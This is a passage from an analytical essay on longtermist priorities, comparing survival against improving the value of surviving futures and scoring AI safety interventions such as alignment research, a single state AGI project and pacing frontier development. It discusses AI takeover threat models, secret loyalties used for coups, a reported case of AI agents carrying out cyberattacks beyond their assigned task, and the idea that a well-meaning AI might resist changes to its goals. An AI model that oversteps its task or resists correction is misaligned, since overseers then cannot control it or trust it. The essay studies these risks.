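Strong World Government fails the test because it reduces the future's quality by 5% to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, from 99% to 100%. If the chance of survival started at 10%, the same tradeoff would be worthwhile.

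The rule uses only ratios, so people can apply it without agreeing on how good surviving futures are. An evaluator who puts K_b at 5% of the best feasible future and one who puts it at 50% will reach the same verdict if they agree that an action makes surviving futures 1% worse. The rule can also compare two actions, x and y, with y's figures replacing the baseline's. Action x is better when K_x/K_y exceeds P_y/P_x. Ranking by survival probability alone therefore puts the worse action first when the action with the lower probability makes surviving futures better by a large enough proportion.

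If K_b is negative, the inequality reverses. Raising survival from 80% to 81% is then worthwhile only if the action also makes surviving futures at least 1.2% less bad. If catastrophe has a fixed, nonzero value D, the rule applies to K_x − D and K_b − D instead, as long as K_b is greater than D.

### What Maxipok claims

Maxipok is the best-known proposal to ignore trajectory impact. On the illustrative figures in *Beyond Existential Risk*, it implies that any action with at least 90% of the largest possible overall impact also has at least 88% of the largest possible existential impact.

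Maxipok would be false in the following decision, which uses invented units. The largest overall impact available is 100, and the largest existential impact is 90. An action with an overall impact of 92 is near-best, so Maxipok implies that its existential impact is at least 88% of 90, or about 79. But its existential impact is only 50, and the other 42 comes from trajectory impact.

The precise Maxipok implies that actions that are near-best overall are also near-best in existential impact, but not the reverse. Another action might have an existential impact of 90 and a trajectory impact of −60, for a total of 30. It isn't near-best overall, so it doesn't count against the precise Maxipok, but someone who ranked actions by survival alone could still choose it. To rely on that ranking, they need a further reason to think that no such action is available.

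Dichotomy is the view that futures cluster near zero or near one high value whatever we do. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions that they consider fairly innocuous, that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster near zero and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. If all three hold, trajectory impact can't amount to much, so an action that is near-best overall must get almost all its value from survival.

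How small the differences have to be depends on how much anyone can affect survival. Let E be the largest existential impact of any available action, and T the largest trajectory impact, whether positive or negative. The action with the largest existential impact is worth at least E − T overall, so a near-best action is worth at least 0.9(E − T). At most T of that value can come from trajectory impact, so the action's existential impact is at least 0.9E − 1.9T. This bound guarantees 0.88E only if T is at most about 1% of E.

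That condition is demanding (the calculation is not in the paper). If the best available action raises survival from 80% to 81%, E is 0.01K_b, and no action may change K by more than about 0.013%. Even if good futures differed from one another by only 1%, which is small beside a gap of 100%, an action that shifted the average by a tenth of that 1% would exceed the limit. The condition is easier to meet when more survival is at stake. If an action could raise survival from 80% to 100%, changes in K of up to about 0.2% would be harmless.

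Defenders of Maxipok can object that these arguments treat a rule of thumb as a theory to be proved true or false. A rule of thumb is good or bad depending on how often it leads people to good choices, compared with other rules they might realistically follow. A funder can know that better actions exist without knowing how to find them, and one who gives up Maxipok and then backs badly chosen attempts to improve the future may do worse than before.

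The objection is fair, but Strong World Government is a case where even a good heuristic needs an exception, because people following the heuristic would knowingly make a permanent sacrifice without weighing what would be lost. MacAskill and Assadi do propose a replacement: working on "grand challenges", their name for events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. At a survival probability of 80%, that means a change of 0.08 percentage points in P, or of 0.1% in K. This widens the list of problems to consider but doesn't rank them, and an evaluator still has to estimate K to decide what belongs on the list.

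### Whether surviving civilisations converge

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity: an object that comes close enough to a planet ends up in orbit or on the ground, while one that stays far enough away escapes. Surviving futures would also form a single cluster if cultural evolution pushed every surviving society into the same mediocre arrangement.

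Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Evolutionary pressure would have little effect on someone without rivals, so the future would depend on what the dictator wanted, and the dictator might ignore moral truths or avoid learning them. Even without a dictator, people who understood the forces pushing them towards one arrangement might cooperate to resist those forces.

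The argument that wealth makes people more generous also has a formal version. In economics, a person with quasilinear utility has preferences of the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. Each extra unit of x adds less satisfaction than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. As an invented example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y/1,000. Someone with 1,000 units spends everything on themselves. Beyond that point another unit of selfish spending adds less than a thousandth, so someone with a million units spends 99.9% of it on moral goods. Even a weak preference for doing good would take over once people were rich enough, and future people may be astronomically rich.

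The weak point is the assumption that selfish wants can be fully satisfied and that moral wants are correct. Some selfish wants have no limit, and even those that one person can satisfy may be limitless across a population. Someone who wants to be the richest person loses interest in money once they are, but if many people share this ambition, they will compete for resources forever. People may also devote the resources they set aside for moral aims to the wrong things, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

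Convergence is more plausible among people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. They have a reason to share evidence and arguments, which could bring their opinions together. People committed to particular causes have less reason to change their minds, because an opponent's evidence may be irrelevant to what they care about. Nobody knows which kind of motive future decision-makers will have, and the defence depends on it.

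### Whether good futures reach a ceiling

Dichotomy might also hold because value has a low upper limit that almost any decent future would approach. One such theory adds up everybody's wellbeing and applies a function that rises more and more slowly:

V = f(Σv_i)

Here v_i is the wellbeing of individual i, and f could be the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which never rises above 1.

The limit has to fall in a narrow range. Suppose, using invented figures, that total wellbeing is 0.01 if humanity stays as it is today and 2 in a pleasant utopia. Applying tanh gives values of 0.01 and 0.96, so the utopia is close to the maximum of 1, and making it ten times larger adds only 0.04. If wellbeing counted for a hundred times as much, today's world would already be worth 0.76, leaving little for the future to add. If it counted for a hundredth as much, the utopia would be worth only 0.02 and a future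 ten times its size would be worth nearly ten times as much, so the value of good futures would again vary widely.

A limit also makes the value of what we do today depend on how well ancient societies and alien civilisations have fared. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd, since those lives seem irrelevant to our choices.

Bad futures pose the greater difficulty. In one thought experiment, a solar system is full of beings who spend their long lives in excruciating pain. A new technology would end all life painlessly with probability p, and otherwise produce a hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if p is above 90%. (*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as p below 0.1, but 0.1 is the limit on 1 − p, the chance of the larger hell.) Many people find it plausible that badness grows with size in this way, and if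 it does, badness has no lower limit. Bad futures then range from slightly worse than nothing to almost unimaginably awful, instead of clustering near zero. Making the worst of them less bad could be the best thing to do, and someone who considered only survival would miss it.

One can reply that beings with lives worse than death would choose to end them, but that assumes they are free to do so.

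### Whether only the best uses of resources matter

A third defence is that most differences between surviving civilisations are negligible. "Valorium" here means whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If it is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to produce, a civilisation that makes valorium has an enormously good future, and the value of any other civilisation's future is close to zero by comparison.

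MacAskill and Assadi state this as a claim about how efficiently future people are likely to use resources. They compare the best uses, defined as those at least 90% as efficient as the very best, with ordinary worthwhile uses. Ordinary uses have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of likely uses. The claim holds if the average efficiency of the ordinary uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the best uses.

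Some evidence suggests that a few experiences are far better than all the others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic fit might be worth ten years. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second most intense, though a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

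Research on perception suggests smaller differences. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work the same way. Both findings could be right, though, if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby may be many times better than eating ice cream.

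MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best experience possible, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. Most people would probably prefer the ten years, but perhaps only because they can't imagine the alternative. These tests also assume that value consists of pleasure. If it consists of satisfied desires or the appreciation of beauty, it isn't clear how to measure the ratio. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given so little evidence.

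### Divided resources

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the value of the future could fall anywhere between the two clusters, because different groups might control different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold half the resources and the others produce a thousandth as much value with theirs, the future is worth 0.5005 of the best possible. A share of 10% gives about 0.10, and a share of 90% about 0.90. A slightly larger share for the right group therefore makes the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. The same is true if most civilisations converge on the good but a few do not, or if value has an upper limit and some groups use their share to produce bad things.

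The number of groups complicates this. If each of four equal groups has an independent 10% chance of using its share well, there is a 66% chance that none does and a 34% chance that at least a quarter of all resources are used well, so surviving futures differ enormously. With 10,000 such groups, the fraction used well will almost always be between 9% and 11%. Surviving futures would then be very similar, and it might seem that the only thing left to influence is whether humanity survives until the division.

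But if better education or better advice from AI systems before the division raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, even a tight cluster would shift, and K would rise by a tenth. Under Dichotomy, no action could do this, but the averaging argument doesn't support that claim. The groups' choices also wouldn't be independent if they all inherited their values from a few earlier institutions or AI systems, and the results would then be as spread out as with a small number of groups.

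### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

An evaluator who isn't sure whether Dichotomy is true should give some weight to each possibility. In the funder's example, project A was worth 0.5 for making survival more likely, and project B was worth 0.8 for improving the futures in which we survive. If A is worth 0.5 whether or not Dichotomy is true, and B is worth nothing if it is true, then B is the better choice when the funder is more than 62.5% confident that Dichotomy is false.

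The threshold rises if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If survival is worth ten times as much in that case, B is the better choice only when the funder is over 94% confident that Dichotomy is false. So it matters whether the moral views that support Dichotomy also imply higher stakes, and judging this requires a common scale for different moral views. MacAskill and Assadi consider several. One sets the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes to be the same on every view. Another does this for the difference between the best outcome and an outcome with zero value, and a third for some small fixed difference, such as whether somebody stubs a toe.

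On every scale MacAskill and Assadi consider, the best futures are no better with a low ceiling on value than without one, so that defence gets no extra weight. The claim about valorium gets extra weight on some scales, including the stubbed toe. But those scales also favour ever more extreme versions of the claim, without limit, and this runaway calculation led MacAskill and Assadi to distrust them.

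To defend convergence, one would have to argue that much less is at stake if there are no objective moral truths to converge on. One reply is that civilisation could fail to converge even if such truths exist, because people who foresaw being persuaded could bind themselves in advance to their original plans, so high stakes don't imply convergence.

### A weaker version of Dichotomy

The strict version of Dichotomy is easy to attack because it allows almost no exceptions. Someone sympathetic to Maxipok could make a weaker claim about the things we could lock in that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes. On this claim, most of them would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. A permanent tyranny fits this description, but an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless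 one doesn't.

This may be enough for a heuristic, which only has to hold in most cases. But it succeeds partly by relabelling. If catastrophe includes every lock-in that destroys 90% of the future's value, much of the work that MacAskill and Assadi favour, such as preventing permanent autocracy, counts as work on survival. The two sides would then fund many of the same projects and disagree mainly about smaller losses. The claim that small lasting losses are rare is also no better supported than the claim that they are common, and Strong World Government needs only one of them.

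### Agreement and conflict over the future

Another reason to concentrate on survival is that people can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. In the symposium Tremlett hosted, Tyler John offered the view, which he called cynical and oversimplified, that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. In a comment on *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), where forum users explained their votes on the same question, Ozzie Gooen worried that if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less.

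This affects what an action is likely to achieve, so it belongs in the estimates of P_x and K_x. A project that provokes rivals into a race might raise K and lower P, and the break-even rule still applies to it. The conflict is not a reason to give trajectory impact no weight. Some changes also avoid it. Delaying decisions about who owns distant star systems takes nothing from anyone now, and John thought powerful people would resist changes less if they didn't alter today's distribution of power.

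### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who accept that both parts matter still have to choose where to put the next dollar. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) approaches this choice with a framework that compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would make).

If P is 80% and K is 10%, as in Forethought's illustrative example, an extra percentage point of K is worth 0.008 and an extra point of P is worth 0.001, so the point of K is worth eight times as much. In general, the ratio of their values is P/K.

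Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. Closing 1% of each shortfall gives the same factor of 36 in favour of K as closing the whole of each. The general ratio is:

P(1 − K)/[K(1 − P)] = [P/(1 − P)]/[K/(1 − K)]

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so this is the odds of P divided by the odds of K, treating K as if it were a probability too. Survival has odds of 4 to 1 and K has odds of 1 to 9, and 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. Odds become extreme when a number is close to 0 or 1, so the ratio is very sensitive to the estimates. The first two rows of this table are additional calculations, and the rest come from Forethought:

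| P | K | Value of one point of K relative to one point of P | Value of closing 1% of K's shortfall relative to P's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

Both ratios are greater than one whenever P is greater than K. MacAskill made this point in a reply under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, noting that if surviving futures are worth 10% or less, flourishing is the larger problem as long as existential risk is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. Someone as pessimistic as Colbourn, who put the risk of extinction at about 90% without a moratorium, would be in the first row.

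Neither ratio measures what a marginal dollar achieves. If a dollar spent on survival raises P by p, and a dollar spent on quality raises K by k, the gains are about pK and kP. Quality is the better investment when k/K is greater than p/P, meaning that the dollar would raise K by a larger proportion than it would raise P. The factor of eight means only that quality is the better investment if a dollar raises K by more than an eighth as many points as it would raise P, and we can't tell from scale whether it can.

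A higher ceiling would also raise the ratio without changing which investment is better. If philosophers concluded that the best feasible future was ten times better than they had thought, and nothing else changed, K would fall from 10% to 1% and the ratio would rise from 36 to 396. The same dollars would still raise P and K by the same proportions. The problem would be larger, but each dollar would solve a correspondingly smaller fraction of it.

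### Estimating what the next dollar does

The framework converts scale into value per dollar by multiplying three quantities: the value of solving 1% of the problem, the percentage solved by a 1% increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar buys. The third is larger for more neglected problems. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and concludes that the two differences roughly cancel out.

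If the differences in neglectedness and tractability did cancel out, only the difference in scale would remain, which Forethought puts at around 100. Taken at face value, its figures make a dollar spent on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as one spent on survival. The essay concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority", and this caution is sensible because the estimates are so uncertain. If neglectedness and tractability can each fall anywhere in its range, their combined effect lies between 0.1 and 10. Multiplying that by a scale ratio of 1.9 to 9,801 gives an advantage of anywhere from about a fifth to about 98,000, which is too wide to guide a budget.

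The neglectedness argument is that most people want to live, so demand for safety should grow as dangers become obvious. Few people feel as strongly about how future generations will use other star systems. The United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million. For a population of about 340 million, avoiding a 0.1% chance that everyone dies would be worth $3.4 trillion (Forethought says over $1 trillion). In Tremlett's symposium, readers doubted that the $10 million figure supports this conclusion. Officials use it to choose between small safety measures, and governments spend very different amounts per life depending on the cause. The figure shows that people have an unmet interest in survival, but not that governments are prepared to spend trillions.

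That interest also makes survival more tractable, since it is easier to show people a danger to themselves than to persuade them to care about something new. Forethought gives other reasons to expect slower progress on flourishing. A company or foundation can on its own stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research, whereas rights for AI systems and rules for space need legislation and often treaties. People may oppose changes that go against their interests, such as welfare rights for AI systems that they would rather use freely. Some of the questions will arise only after AI has become very advanced, when early work may be irrelevant and AI systems may do most of the thinking. A new field might also take years to produce anything, so work on flourishing looks better if very advanced AI is at least three years away.

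Forethought's most general reply is that tractability varies less between problems than one might expect. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem, then a problem ten times as hard needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10%. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as easy, and few important problems are that easy and still unsolved. But this argument applies only to problems where progress is possible, and more money won't help if the effects of trajectory work don't last.

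The reply that most influenced MacAskill is historical. He was once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover or engineered pandemics, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Now there are dozens of organisations. This shows that a field can grow to absorb money and talent, but it is weaker evidence that the field has reduced the risk. It is also a single success chosen in hindsight, without a count of the fields that looked hopeless at first and stayed that way.

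Forethought recommends a mixed portfolio, which makes mathematical sense if returns diminish. A funder should put each additional dollar towards whichever factor it raises by the larger proportion, until the two proportions are equal. The resulting split could be even or very uneven. For individuals, Forethought expects personal fit to be decisive in many cases, because someone with a talent for technical research may achieve far more there than in a field that is not yet established.

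### The Existential Choices debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum asked all its users about the statement debated in Tremlett's symposium. As proposed in *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), it said that lowering the chance of our extinction is a better use of marginal effort than raising the value of the futures we survive into. Marginal effort meant the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two goals. Users marked their view on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add a comment.

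*Best of*, the week's round-up, presents the final vote as an image, without a count or an average in the text. An average would be hard to interpret because voters answered different questions. The statement's definition of extinction left out takeovers that intelligent AI systems survive, so most AI safety work counted as raising the value of the future. In the discussion thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt followed that definition and disagreed with the statement, while holding that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition and fairly strongly agreed. They voted on opposite sides although both treated AI takeover as an existential danger. In a post collected on *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill had warned that he expected few people to both understand the statement properly and agree with it.

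The comments are more informative than the vote. Those who favoured preventing extinction often cited tractability. Buck Shlegeris, who posts as Buck, thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and several others gave the same reason. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best projects of this kind but expected most of what people would do to be confused or doomed. These voters mostly accepted the argument from scale but rejected its conclusion, which is consistent because scale alone doesn't determine how much a dollar achieves.

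Robi Rahman argued that new technologies are most dangerous in their early years, so we should focus on surviving those years and improve the future later. He also raised the counterargument that the arrival of superintelligence could be both the most dangerous moment and the one that determines which values govern the future. If so, we can't put off improving the future until the danger has passed.

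Tremlett gave moral uncertainty as a second reason for favouring survival. A vision of the future that looked fine a century ago would probably seem bad today, so he was uncomfortable doing more than ensuring there is a future. Kenneth Diao replied that this reasoning undermines itself, because a future we have reason to expect to be bad isn't worth saving. The reply goes too far if later generations can correct our mistakes, but it shows that preferring survival already involves a judgement about K. John Salter, by contrast, expected the far future to be bad on balance, which would make preventing extinction harmful, and several voters cared most about avoiding futures full of suffering.

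A final group rejected the choice between existential and trajectory impact. Peter Wildeford said that much everyday policy work covers many dangers at once, most of which would not cause extinction. Darren McKee gave promoting democracy as an example of work that helps with both. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few interventions differ predictably in this respect.

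That would be a good reason to ignore the split if it were true of the actions being compared. For example, two invented projects both start from a P of 0.80 and a K of 0.100. One raises them to 0.81 and 0.101, and the other to 0.808 and 0.104. The second is better overall (P × K is 0.0840 against 0.0818) although it does less for survival, so an evaluator who ranked them by survival would choose the wrong one. But if the evaluator can't predict which project would do more for K, the best estimate of K is the same for both, and the one with the higher survival probability is the better choice.

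## Applying the split to AI safety interventions

The worksheet below scores five AI safety interventions from the same starting point. P_b is 0.80 and K_b is 0.10, as in Forethought's illustrative example, and D_b is zero. The changes in P, K and D are all invented. The results follow from the three-part formula, which has a separate term for changes in D.

| Intervention | Change in P | Change in K | Change in D | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Change in value given catastrophe | Total |
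|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | +0.001 | 0 | 0 | +0.0001 | 0 | 0 | +0.0001 |
| Choosing better values for AI | 0 | +0.001 | 0 | 0 | +0.0008 | 0 | +0.0008 |
| One state-run frontier project | +0.03 | −0.005 | 0 | +0.003 | −0.00415 | 0 | −0.00115 |
| A pause in frontier development | +0.02 | +0.002 | 0 | +0.002 | +0.00164 | 0 | +0.00364 |
| Making a misaligned AI's future less bad | 0 | 0 | +0.002 | 0 | 0 | +0.0004 | +0.0004 |

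The pause ranks first and the state-run project last, but different guesses would change the order, so the ranking isn't evidence about the real interventions. The interventions also differ in scale. The first, second and fifth rows could be research programmes, while the other two are decisions for governments. A funder could only make a pause slightly more likely. A campaign that raised its probability by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 0.00364 = 0.0000364, about a third as much as the alignment row. To match work on AI values, the campaign would have to raise it by 22 percentage points.

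The next table changes one input in each row, holding the others fixed, until the sign or the ranking changes:

| Intervention | Input | Starting value | Turning point | Result beyond the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Change in K | 0 | −0.000125 | It does harm |
| Choosing better values for AI | Change in K | +0.001 | +0.000125 | It ranks below alignment research |
| One state-run frontier project | Change in K | −0.005 | −0.0036 | It does good |
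| A pause in frontier development | Change in K | +0.002 | −0.0024 | It does harm |
| Making a misaligned AI's future less bad | Change in D | +0.002 | +0.004 | It ranks above choosing better values |

At these starting values, one percentage point of K is worth about eight points of P. A grant's side effect on K could therefore outweigh everything the grant does for survival, even if the side effect seems too small to mention in a grant report.

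### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It raises P if it makes a takeover less likely. The worksheet holds K fixed, but alignment research could plausibly raise or lower it.

Alignment work could raise K because people might rely on well-aligned AI to decide what kind of future they want. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists AI-assisted moral reflection and AI that is better than any human at finding new ethical arguments among the ways to improve such decisions before they become permanent. An AI system with different, hidden goals would be dangerous to rely on for advice on these questions.

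But an obedient AI system serves whoever controls it, and a small group could use one to seize power. If alignment research turned one in 800 surviving futures from a future of average value into a dictatorship with no value, K would fall by 0.000125, enough to cancel the gain in survival.

People could also lose control even if every AI system did as its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice keep these institutions responsive to people, and both weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. Alignment research that only made individual AI systems obedient wouldn't stop this. The paper classes the problem as an existential risk, so an evaluator who agrees would record it in P instead of K.

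### Human control and AI control

The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what happens instead. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group using AI.

An average AI system might have better values than an average person, because developers can reward AI systems for being kind and honest during training and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. Evolution, by contrast, often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still gain from selfish behaviour during their lives.

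Whoever takes over is unlikely to be average, though. An AI system that seizes power has resisted at least part of its training, so its values are probably worse than its developers hoped. Davidson treats this as only moderate evidence about its values, because developers could fail to make a system accept correction but still make it care about human welfare. A person who seizes power is likely to be more narcissistic and callous than most, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. The AI would also be less likely to make catastrophic blunders, such as mishandling threats, though a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid those too.

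Davidson's main doubt about the argument is about how developers will train future systems. Training on automated tasks such as writing software rewards a system for finishing the job, and may give it drives that have little to do with human welfare. An AI with those drives could use the future for things that are almost worthless to us. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, which makes this doubt look more serious. We can't infer from the attacks what the agents would do with lasting power, but the attacks weaken the argument because it relied on how well-behaved AI systems seemed in early 2025.

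A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, recalled that several people there had considered the question before and reached the opposite conclusion, that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Alignment research can be worthwhile even if Davidson is right that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover, because human takeover is only one possible alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI takeover is worth 0.02, human takeover 0.01, and a future in which people share control 0.10. Preventing AI takeover then does harm only if it leads to human takeover more than about 89% of the time. If human takeover is instead worth −0.10, the threshold falls to 40%. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how often alignment would lead to human takeover, as well as judge which kind of takeover is worse.

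### Choosing better values for AI

The increase of 0.001 in the second row is 1% of K_b and applies only if the improvement lasts. With the 5% chance of lasting from the earlier example, the total drops from 0.0008 to 0.00004, less than half the value of the alignment row. Work on values is worth more than alignment research only if the improvement has more than a 12.5% chance of lasting.

Davidson gives an example of this work. Developers usually train a software-writing AI on solitary tasks and score it automatically. They could instead put it in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how it treats them. Davidson thinks a system trained this way would be less likely to attempt a takeover and would create a better future if it succeeded, which would raise both P and D. K would also rise if the same habits made AI a better influence in futures that people control.

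Good values could also make a system harder to control. A system that cares deeply about human welfare has reason to seek the power to protect it and to stop people from changing the system's goals. If better values lowered P by about 0.8 percentage points, that would cancel the gain in K.

### One state-run frontier project

Some AI governance plans would merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under the United States government. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging these efforts would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. This conclusion is very uncertain, and the paper leaves open whether a single project would raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover.

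The argument for a higher P is that rival companies neglect safety to move faster, and a merger would remove the rivalry. According to *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of centralisation, separate projects may also find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft, since with several companies, a thief who wants a powerful model only has to break into the least secure one.

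Teams within a merged project can also race each other, and regulation might restrain separate companies without a merger. Rivalry also helps safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal American models, and politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop.

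K could fall because there would be no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker in comparison. Insiders could more easily give the systems secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group) and use those systems to stage a coup. The government could reduce these dangers by limiting the project's legal powers and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But it could later reverse those policies, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

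Forethought thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. With the worksheet's other inputs unchanged, a well-designed single project that lowered K by only 0.002 would total +0.00134, and a badly designed one that lowered it by 0.01 would total −0.0053. A score for "centralisation" therefore means little unless evaluators specify which version they are scoring.

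The result also depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. People who think it is much higher may expect a merger to add more to P. The row turns positive if P rises by more than 4.2 percentage points, rather than the 3 assumed here.

The definition of catastrophe can reverse the sign of the project's existential impact. Suppose the whole fall in K comes from a 5% chance that the project turns a surviving future into a permanent dictatorship worth nothing. If the dictatorship counts as survival, the existential impact is +0.003. If it counts as a catastrophe, P_x is 0.83 × 0.95 = 0.7885, K doesn't change, and the existential impact is −0.00115. The total impact is −0.00115 either way, but a follower of Maxipok would support the project under the first definition and oppose it under the second.

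### Pausing and pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They weren't calling for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. They want these tools, which they say the world lacks (Fortune, 2026), because society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve security and oversight (Reece, 2026).

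The option to pause is worth more than a commitment to pause if people use it well. Suppose a pause is equally likely to be worth +0.004 or −0.004, depending on circumstances that will become clear later. Committing to it now has an expected value of zero, while being able to pause only if it proves beneficial is worth 0.002. This advantage disappears if governments can't tell the two cases apart, and the tools for pausing could do harm if a government used them to control its rivals. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator thezvi strongly endorsed the letter's request while noting that it would not change the current pace.

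Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He made clear that he didn't mean halting training or technical progress. In passages that The Indian Express quotes, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if people used the time to advance alignment. He proposed three steps:

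- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

This is the main argument for expecting a slowdown to raise P, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much. The worksheet's two-point increase would remove a tenth of the 20% risk. That figure is for a pause, which is more drastic than what Amodei proposed, and it assumes that most developers take part. Getting them to do so is difficult because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), any company that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage.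 In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. If only the most careful companies paused, P could fall because careless ones would take the lead. A partial pause that lowered P by one percentage point and left K unchanged would be worth −0.001.

Governments face a similar problem. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he favoured tighter restrictions on selling China advanced chips. That condition protects the American lead, but it also gives China less reason to join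 an agreement that won't fully work without China.

A pause could raise K by giving people more time to think before they make permanent choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international agreements and limits on computing power among the ways to gain that time. But a pause could also lower K if the wrong people used the time to get ahead. Amodei warns in his first essay that authoritarian powers may control AI if Western companies don't build it. A pause might also preserve the lead of the two American companies that Alberto thinks dominate the frontier. If a pause raises survival by two points, as in the worksheet, it does more harm than good if it lowers K by more than 0.0024.

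The delay itself has almost no effect on the worksheet's result. If a civilisation would otherwise spend a million years at a steady level of value, losing two of those years lowers K by about 0.0000002, less than a ten-thousandth of the pause's total. But Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who gives special weight to people alive today will consider the delay far more harmful.

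In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation. It argued that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like a roll of the dice. In other words, what companies do can change P. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agreed, but objected that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of responsible behaviour, and so encourages other companies to do both. The example may raise P and the racing may lower it, but nobody has measured either effect.

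### Making a misaligned AI's future less bad

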